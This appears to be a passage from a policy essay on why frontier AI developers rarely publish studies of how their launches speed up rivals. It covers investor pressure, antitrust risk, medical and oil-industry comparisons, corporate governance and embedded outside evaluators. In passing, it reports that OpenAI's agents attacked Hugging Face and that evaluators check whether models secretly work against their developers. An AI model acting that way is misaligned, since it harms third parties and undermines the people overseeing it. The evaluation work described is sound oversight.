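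Amodei made his clearest concession about Anthropic's effect on the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. He argued that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, but wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads this as an admission that Anthropic's racing causes others to race.

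The admission that Anthropic's lead makes other developers go faster would be equally true of OpenAI if OpenAI were ahead, so it remains at level 3. Amodei thought that Anthropic's record justified its strategy overall, but he did not estimate the size of the acceleration. A shareholder who read the essay that Monday could not tell from it whether Anthropic's lead had sped up other developers by a few days or by several months.

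## Is investor pressure the best explanation of what is missing?

Investor pressure probably isn't the best explanation for the missing research on racing, at least on its own. No frontier developer appears to have published a level 4 study since OpenAI's forecasts in 2023, including those that don't need to raise outside money. Secrecy, fear of lawsuits, the difficulty of the work and a sincere belief in taking part in the race could each explain some of the gap.

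Still, statements from inside the industry support the suspicion about money. In January 2026, Dario Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", according to Quartz. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) recounts him telling Fortune that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission with commercial pressure. If investors are the main obstacle, developers that depend on outside capital should publish less about their part in the race than those that don't, and the findings they hold back should mainly be ones that would lower their valuation.

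### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Publishing research can help competitors, whoever owns the company. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind put a six-month embargo on some papers to keep rivals from benefiting. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies across the industry keeping private what they might once have shared. A study of the race would contain details rivals would like to know, such as how the developer chooses its launch dates and which tests it drops when it is in a hurry.

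But those secrets lose their value over time, and OpenAI's plans for March 2023 would be almost useless to a rival now. Yet OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a follow-up that checks its forecasters' predictions against later events. Secrecy could easily explain a six-month delay, but it is a poor explanation for a gap of more than three years.

Fear of lawsuits lasts longer, because an old finding can still turn up in court. The best evidence of this fear comes from Meta, which funds its AI work largely from advertising profits. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn answers US senators' questions about his six years at Meta, where he studied children's safety in virtual reality. He writes that company lawyers often told him a study couldn't go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office quotes another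 whistleblower on a "variety of topics going un-researched", including bullying and grooming.

Meta denies this. It says that its lawyers neither approve nor reject projects and never edit results. In a statement quoted in documents from the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the company calls it uncontroversial for lawyers to advise researchers. Meta also says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replies that he and other whistleblowers did many of those studies under the restrictions they describe.

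The timing in his account fits fear of legal trouble better than investor pressure. He says that lawyers edited nearly all of his reports after 2021, when the former employee Frances Haugen leaked Meta's internal research, and Meta wasn't raising money from new investors then. But shareholders still figure in his account, since he also thinks Meta avoided learning how many young children used its headsets because removing those children would reduce engagement.

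If an allegation in court filings is true, Meta was already avoiding unwelcome results before the leak. The filings allege that Meta stopped a 2020 study, Project Mercury, after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, HackerNoon reports.

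Fear of lawsuits should discourage research on racing less than research on children. A school district can sue Meta over harm to its pupils, but it's hard to think who could sue an AI developer because its launch made a rival hurry. It's more realistic for developers to worry about regulators, as Sam Altman did when he complained about *Decoding Intentions*.

### Antitrust law

Since September 2026, developers have had a new reason to be careful about discussing the pace of AI development. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the company that runs xAI's business) and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow it down. The plaintiffs say the alleged agreement could harm paying customers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

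Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. Amodei wrote that competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day Chris Lehane said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as an acceptance, and the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. No court has ruled on these claims.

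In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains why lawyers take the antitrust risk seriously. When competitors agree to limit output, US courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. Even when a court does hear one, it may not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) are less sympathetic and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

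Neither view explains why a developer wouldn't study itself. Antitrust law applies to agreements, and Felstead thinks even a pause by one company raises little concern. Antitrust could explain why developers haven't run a joint study, because they would have to show each other their launch plans. It can't explain much of the silence before September 2026 about matters a company could investigate alone.

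Antitrust risk and investor pressure also give a developer reasons to hide different results. A finding that its launches made rivals speed up would help the defendants in the consumers' lawsuit, since it would show them competing hard. A finding that rivals slowed down whenever the developer did would be much more awkward for them, because it could look like coordination. Investors would probably prefer the second finding, which suggests that a developer can be careful without falling behind. If developers start publishing only one kind of result, that will be some evidence of whether they worry more about antitrust liability or about investors.

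### The difficulty of measuring a rival's reaction

A developer may have published nothing about its effect on rivals because it can't see their plans and so doesn't know what the effect was. If so, we would expect every developer to be silent, however much money it has, and people without shareholders to struggle to work out the effect too.

Outsiders can sometimes see one AI developer react to another. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 pushed OpenAI to declare a "code red", an internal emergency, in late 2025. Google had declared its own after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both cases are good evidence that one developer influenced another, but they don't show how large the effect was.

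OpenAI knows what its code red changed, including any tests it shortened and any launches it moved, but Google, which caused the reaction, doesn't have those records. For this reason, a level 4 study would be hard even at a company with no shareholders.

The difficulty of estimating effects on rivals doesn't excuse OpenAI from publishing how it reacted to Gemini 3. If OpenAI reported that it had brought a launch forward by five weeks and cut ten days of testing, Google would have most of what it needs for a level 4 finding about itself. Difficulty explains quite well why estimates of effects on rivals are missing, but not why developers publish so little about their own reactions. Fear of investors, lawyers or competitors is a more plausible explanation for that.

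### Staying in the race to make it safer

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company can do more good at the frontier than outside it. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the founders hoped AI would be less dangerous with Anthropic in the industry than without it. Anthropic would develop safety methods that others could copy, and competition would push them to adopt good practices. He calls this process a race to the top.

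Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done this, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

The critics' case starts with events before Anthropic existed. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to journalist Karen Hao's book about the company, he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. In January 2020, he and several other future founders of Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data, computing power and parameters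 (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper gave any competitor who read it a better reason to buy more chips.

Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. But Google's leaders declined to pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. This suggests that GPT-3 had a limited effect, and that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after Amodei had left, had a much larger one. Critics in the AI safety movement answer that ChatGPT would have come years later without the earlier work. They may be right, but nobody knows how soon another team would have tried the same thing.

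The same people then founded a company that competes at the frontier. Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. He says Anthropic has "made many mistakes" but has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi is unconvinced. He thinks making others race isn't worth it if the safety practices they copy aren't good enough. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can pull others toward better practices without being in the lead, though less strongly.

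Whether the founders or the critics are right depends on the size of two effects that nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic didn't exist, and that rivals copying its safety practices lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. The founders were right if Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI development adds back 3 points, making the risk 18%, but the critics were right if it adds 8 points, making the risk 23%.

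The benefit is as hard to measure as the harm. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach points out that all three companies may have been responding to similar pressure from regulators. He suggests comparing how quickly capabilities spread between developers with how quickly safety practices do. He judged that the evidence up to May 2026 leaned towards capabilities spreading faster.

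Amodei also has an argument that the harm was small in earlier years. In September 2026, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, making rivals hurry does much more harm today than it did then. But a developer that sped up the field in 2023 also brought forward today's more dangerous models, leaving governments less time to prepare for them.

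A developer that sincerely holds this belief may consider the matter settled and never study its effect on the pace, even though it has more reason than anyone to do so, since its justification for existing depends on the answer. Felstead suggests that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. Such a developer would then publish stories about its good influence and no estimate of the acceleration, which is roughly what Anthropic has done. A company trying to please its investors might well publish the same thing.

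### Do warnings bring in money?

Some critics think developers instead have a financial incentive to talk about danger, either because it makes their products sound powerful or because it leads to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

In September, Gil Luria told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were big enough to shape regulation and keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers can't enter the market. The article cites Amodei's support for letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

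Trent (2026) makes the marketing argument in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writing that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "It is called 'existential risk.'" His evidence is mostly that Amodei's call to slow down came within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, and an Anthropic report on misuse of its models. Karpf adds that Anthropic was boasting at the same time about a potential market of $30 trillion. The Business Times reported that Byron Deeter, an Anthropic investor, praised the "unique set of disclosures" in the company's draft prospectus.

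This shows that warnings and fundraising can go together, but not that the warnings brought in the money. Anthropic's revenue was growing very quickly, which is reason enough to buy its shares. At least one technology investor, Gavin Baker, thinks the warnings do damage. He complained in August that Amodei had fuelled the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei replied that the public mistrusts AI companies because they haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

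He also rejected the charge of regulatory capture, which David Sacks had repeated on the same podcast. Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. One example he gives, according to The Code's copy of his post, is California's SB 53, which he says exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also wants any limits on pace to apply to the very best models, not those catching up.

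That answer is fair for start-ups, which could benefit from a limit that applies only at the frontier. It is less fair for a rival with plenty of money and a better idea, because the limit would let such a rival catch up with Anthropic but not pull ahead. Anthropic would lose some of its lead but gain protection against falling behind, so whether the limit helped it would depend on how strong it expected to be.

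Even if warnings help a company raise money, the effect probably stops well before level 4. "AI could be catastrophic" (level 1) suggests the company has built something extraordinary. "Competition makes AI more dangerous" (level 2) supports rules that apply to everyone, and a large company can usually afford to comply. But "our spring launch led a rival to halve its testing" gives regulators a specific company to restrict, and it adds little to the impression of power the first two statements created.

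The same financial reason could therefore lead a developer both to warn about extinction and to avoid studying its own launches. Anthropic's many warnings are thus weak evidence against investor pressure at level 4, though they do count against the simpler theory that investors make companies hide anything alarming.

### Comparing developers by how they raise money

The explanations make somewhat different predictions about who should publish self-critical race analysis.

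| Explanation | Google DeepMind and Meta, funded mainly by a profitable parent business | OpenAI after taking large investments | Research groups without shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor pressure | More than OpenAI and Anthropic | Less than before | Free to publish |
| Trade secrecy | Equally little | Less, as competition grows | Free to publish, but short of data |
| Fear of lawsuits and regulators | Equally little | Less, as it becomes a bigger target | Mostly free to publish |
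| Antitrust limits | Company studies continue, but no joint ones | Little change | Free to publish |
| Difficulty of measurement | Equally little | Little change | Very little |
| Belief that taking part lowers risk | Little, if leaders share the belief | Little change | Free to publish |

Google DeepMind and Meta are the most useful comparison. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Google needs to borrow less for its AI build-out than the other giant cloud companies, and that its cash let DeepMind's scientists explore with less worry about revenue. If outside fundraising were the main obstacle, Google DeepMind would have been the developer most likely to study its part in the race. Instead it tightened its publication rules, and neither it nor Meta appears to have published a level 4 study.

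This is only mild evidence, because such studies are rare everywhere. Suppose each of the two companies would have had a 30% chance of publishing one if outside fundraising were the main obstacle, and a 10% chance otherwise. The chance that neither published is then 49% in the first case (0.7 × 0.7) and 81% in the second (0.9 × 0.9). Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that fundraising is the main obstacle at about 38%. (The percentages are invented, and a larger gap between 30% and 10% would make the evidence stronger.)

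The comparison is also imperfect because Google and Meta have shareholders who care about AI. It suggests that a developer can be silent without depending on new outside money, but it can't show that a listed company's managers ignore the share price.

OpenAI's history is harder to interpret. As a nonprofit, it promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing in some circumstances, but no one seems to have found a level 4 study that it published. It published the GPT-4 forecasts in March 2023, two months after Microsoft announced a large investment, which is the opposite of what investor pressure would predict. Nothing similar has followed as OpenAI has raised far larger sums, and that does fit the investor explanation. But over those years OpenAI also faced stronger competitors, more lawsuits and more attention from regulators, and it lost Miles Brundage and other people who cared about the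 subject, so almost every explanation in the table fits the period after 2023.

METR and Epoch AI have no shareholders. Both publish extensively on how fast AI is improving, but neither appears to have estimated how much one developer's launch shifted the date of another's. This supports the explanation that such estimates are hard to make. It also fits the explanation that developers keep the relevant data secret, because both groups depend on developers for much of the data they would need. When METR assessed research speed at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

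A group can have no shareholders and still not be wholly independent. The American Conservative points out that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that charity, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a reason to check METR's work on Anthropic carefully, but they don't show that METR has avoided any subject.

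Investor pressure, trade secrecy and legal fear would each lead a developer to keep its own testing records private. Inside a company, they may not even be separate reasons. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which advises firms considering a joint slowdown, lists antitrust law alongside trade secrets, private lawsuits and fiduciary duties, including those directors owe to shareholders. A lawyer who opposed a study of the race could cite all of these in one memo, and the researcher who received it might never learn which one was decisive.

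## What has protected research from a sponsor's financial interest?

Medicine has the best evidence on how to protect research from a sponsor's financial interest. Large heart trials began to produce far fewer favourable results at about the time researchers had to declare in advance what they would measure. AI developers have no such rule for research on the AI race. They have unusual boards, and two developers have agreed to give outside evaluators access, but these arrangements mostly allow a developer to publish awkward findings and don't require it to.

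### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to have favourable results on whether a product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The ratio for results on harms was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and its interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so it is too imprecise to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

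The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the real treatment, so sloppy methods don't explain the difference. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers noted in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) that sponsors can also influence a study by how they frame its question. For example, a company can learn very little from an otherwise flawless trial if it tests its drug against too low a dose of a competitor's.

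Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies prefer to spend money on drugs they expect to work. The same doubt applies to newer figures in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. When industry alone paid for a trial, 92% of results favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when industry shared the cost.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials on a public website before publishing them, and had declared the main outcome in advance. They had not registered any of the earlier trials this way.

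Registration could have made the difference by requiring researchers to declare a main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, and without a declared outcome, researchers might have presented that benefit as the point of the trial. Company money didn't prevent the disappointing results, since 23 of the 25 trials had received some industry funding or free drugs.

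Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change. The government institute also became much more involved in running its trials around 2000, and ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit.

### What ExxonMobil knew

ExxonMobil's scientists did sound research that was awkward for their employer. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes analysed every projection they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' papers from 1977 to 2003. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those from independent models.

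Supran and colleagues say that ExxonMobil publicly exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged climate models. The company has said that its critics' accusations are false. In PIK's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran calls the analysis "the nail-in-the-coffin" of that defence. Two of the study's authors disclose that they have given expert input in lawsuits against oil companies. That is a reason to read their account of the company's motives with care, but anyone can check the company's projections against recorded temperatures.

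ExxonMobil published some of its research. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers. The company's scientists could publish in journals while its public relations staff told a much larger audience something else. The internal memos stayed private until journalists uncovered them in 2015, 38 years after the earliest one in the study.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison with oil is limited. ExxonMobil's projections were roughly at level 1 on the levels of admission, because they covered the effect of fossil fuels in general and not how much ExxonMobil's own sales added. The company disputed even that general effect, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic state level 1 openly, and some of their staff do so very bluntly. An AI developer would repeat ExxonMobil's behaviour if it had good evidence that its launches made rivals cut their testing but told the public that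 nobody could know. No public evidence shows that any developer has such a finding.

Drug trials are also much easier to judge than studies of the AI race. Doctors agree that a heart attack is a bad outcome, and they can give a drug to half of the patients and a placebo to the rest. There is no agreed outcome for the AI race, and a developer can't randomly choose which of its rivals are exposed to a model launch. Lundh and colleagues could calculate a ratio because medicine has produced thousands of trials, but nobody can calculate one from the single published level 4 study.

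Medicine's lesson about how funding biases research probably applies to AI developers too. If bias enters through the choice of question and the wording of the conclusion, careful methods won't remove it. For example, a developer could measure its own engineers' output very accurately but never study how that output affects a rival's schedule.

### Anthropic's directors, trustees and founders

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to weigh other people's interests against its shareholders', but Delaware law gives those people no way to enforce that duty. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors would have some legal protection whether they wanted to publish a costly finding or keep it private.

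Anthropic has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the shares for this reason. If the price already includes such a discount, an unwelcome finding should lower it slightly less than it otherwise would.

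The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure most able to make the company publish a finding. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect a majority of the board. Directors are entitled to see the company's records, so a majority who learned of a withheld study could order its publication. But the trustees have no disclosed power to publish anything themselves. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, their agreement is private and they need not make public filings. Outsiders therefore cannot easily learn whether the trustees have ever asked about the AI race.

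They also lacked that majority in early October, when one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules before the IPO, the chief executive broke ties.

The choice of directors may matter more than their formal powers. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that, at the time of the public filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan should know about registering trials from his work at Novartis. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

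Anthropic gave its founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though not on the trust's seats. This stops impatient investors from blocking a study of Anthropic's effect on the AI race, but it also lets the founders block one. If shareholders proposed such a study and every ordinary share was voted in favour, the founders could still defeat it by 50.1% to 49.9%. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express, so four of the seven could presumably decide.

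The seven founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each kept nearly 240 million shares after the IPO, including options, according to Financial Express. Those shares are worth about $20 billion at the offering price. One founder, Jack Clark, leads the Anthropic Institute, which is probably where the company would most naturally do research on the race. A 1% fall in the share price would cost him about $200 million on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so much of the loss would fall on the causes they intend to support.

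### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it and can appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated safety terms before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on that restructuring.

Under those terms, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, even by halting a release.

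The rule for OpenAI's directors is stronger than Anthropic's duty to balance interests. If OpenAI learned that one of its launches had led a rival to halve its testing, and this counted as a safety question, the directors couldn't cite the share price as a reason to hide it. They could still cite trade secrets or the risk of a lawsuit. The terms also don't clearly require OpenAI to study its rivals.

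The attorneys general supervise charities and can demand records, so they could ask for such a study themselves. They are much more likely than most outsiders to see something OpenAI has withheld, but they would need a reason to look.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI. It owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion, so a 1% fall in its value would have cost the Foundation $1.3 billion. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. They could sincerely believe that a paper damaging to the company would do less good than the medical research the lost money might have paid for.

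### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to act on their September promises to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of groups but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because evaluators can see only some of what OpenAI's own researchers can, and how much they see depends on the task.

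The terms below come from that article and from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people have offices, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. | Its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. |
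| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people have four months with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers. | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |

Evaluators had to bargain for these rights. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA.

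METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to ensuring that findings critical of the company become public. If someone from METR saw a manager cancel a week of testing because a rival was about to launch, METR could presumably report it as a company practice. An evaluator who received only the finished model would probably never know about it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar argument about dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face well before outsiders usually test a model.

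Apollo has less freedom to use what it hears at OpenAI. It can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm a point. This restriction seriously limits research on the race, because people may have discussed the reason for a hurried launch without writing it down.

Redactions could cause the same problem at Anthropic. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. A study of the race would need some of that information, along with launch plans, which are at least as sensitive. METR's November assessment, which Anthropic redacted heavily, suggests how much of such a study could be removed.

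A more basic obstacle is that none of the evaluators' assignments described here includes estimating how one developer's launch affected another. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers the same danger. SecureBio is looking at weapons.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, so under a similar system a regulator might learn that a launch had made the AI race more dangerous without the public finding out.

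### Audits and whistleblowers

Illinois's audit law, unlike California's SB 53, requires outside auditors. For AI safety, auditors usually check a company against its own published rules. If those rules don't mention rivals, the auditor has little reason to ask for a study of how rivals affect the company. An audit might still produce useful evidence. If a developer promised six weeks of testing and did three, it would have to explain why, and the reason might involve a rival's launch date.

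SB 53 protects employees whose work involves critical safety risks when they report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act. They need reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. A paper estimating that a launch moved a rival's release forward by ten weeks would not easily meet this test, because SB 53 counts only catastrophes that a developer's own model helps to cause. A researcher who gave the paper to a newspaper would not be protected either.

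The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It would also stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up their rights under the act, which would help with agreements like the ones OpenAI once gave departing employees. But it would protect only reports to officials, Congress and people inside the company, so the public would learn of a finding only if one of them released it.

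When Anthropic went public, its staff gained another way to report concealed findings. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and in large cases the SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. An employee who knew that Anthropic had concealed a material finding might therefore be protected and even receive a large award. An employee whose finding mattered to the public but not to shareholders could expect neither protection nor an award under securities law.

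Whistleblower laws also depend on a researcher having something to reveal. They can help if she has an unpublished paper, but they can't do much if her manager never let her start the research.

### Research that would cost less to publish

A developer could register a study before a launch by depositing a plan with an outside body. The plan would list the rivals and records the study would examine, what it would measure, and its publication deadline. The plan could stay sealed until launch day so that competitors learned nothing from it.

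Registration would reduce what a developer gains by hiding a bad result. In the earlier example based on Dye's model, a developer with the worst possible result would be worth $900 billion if it published. If it stayed silent and investors thought there was a 50% chance that it had done a study, it would be worth about $983 billion. Once the study is on a register, investors know that it exists. In the model, they then assume that a developer that misses its publication date got the worst possible result and value it at $900 billion, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

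Registration hasn't always worked as well as the heart trials suggest. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, possibly because researchers registered the most promising trials first. *Preregistration in practice* found no lower proportion of positive results among preregistered psychology studies, although they had larger samples. An AI developer could similarly register only the launches that had no rival close behind. A rule requiring registration of every major launch would prevent this, but a government or an industry agreement would have to impose it.

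Outside researchers could also write the study under a contract that gave them the records and a guaranteed right to publish. METR's terms at Anthropic would be a good starting point, whereas OpenAI's programme for outside economists makes publication subject to a company review. But the developer would still choose the researchers, and those hoping for access to next year's records might soften their conclusions.

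Outsiders have biases too. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies without industry money reported larger benefits from statins, which lower cholesterol, than industry-sponsored studies did. The industry-sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 cases compared with 21 of 28 for the others, though that difference could be due to chance. An academic would get far more attention for showing that an OpenAI launch had sped up the AI race than for showing that it had no effect.

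Several developers could instead give their records to a trusted group that published only a combined result. If four developers' launches had brought rivals' releases forward by 1, 2, 3 and 10 weeks, the group would publish the average, 4 weeks. Investors would have no reason to single out one company, and regulators would have evidence for a rule that applied to all four.

However, the average would be unfair to the developer whose launch had sped up its rivals by only a week, so that developer would have a good reason to publish its own figure. The average for the other three would then be 5 weeks, so the developer with a figure of 2 weeks would want to publish as well. If the developer with a figure of 3 weeks followed, everyone would know which company was responsible for the 10 weeks. The four could agree in advance to keep their figures private, but then the public would never learn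 that one company had caused most of the acceleration.

Developers would also be sharing launch plans while a lawsuit accuses several of them of coordinating their pace. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had guidelines for health care companies that wanted to pool information about prices and costs. The agencies normally did not challenge a survey if an outside party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies took part, and no company accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. There are barely five frontier developers, so one refusal could leave a similar study with too few participants.
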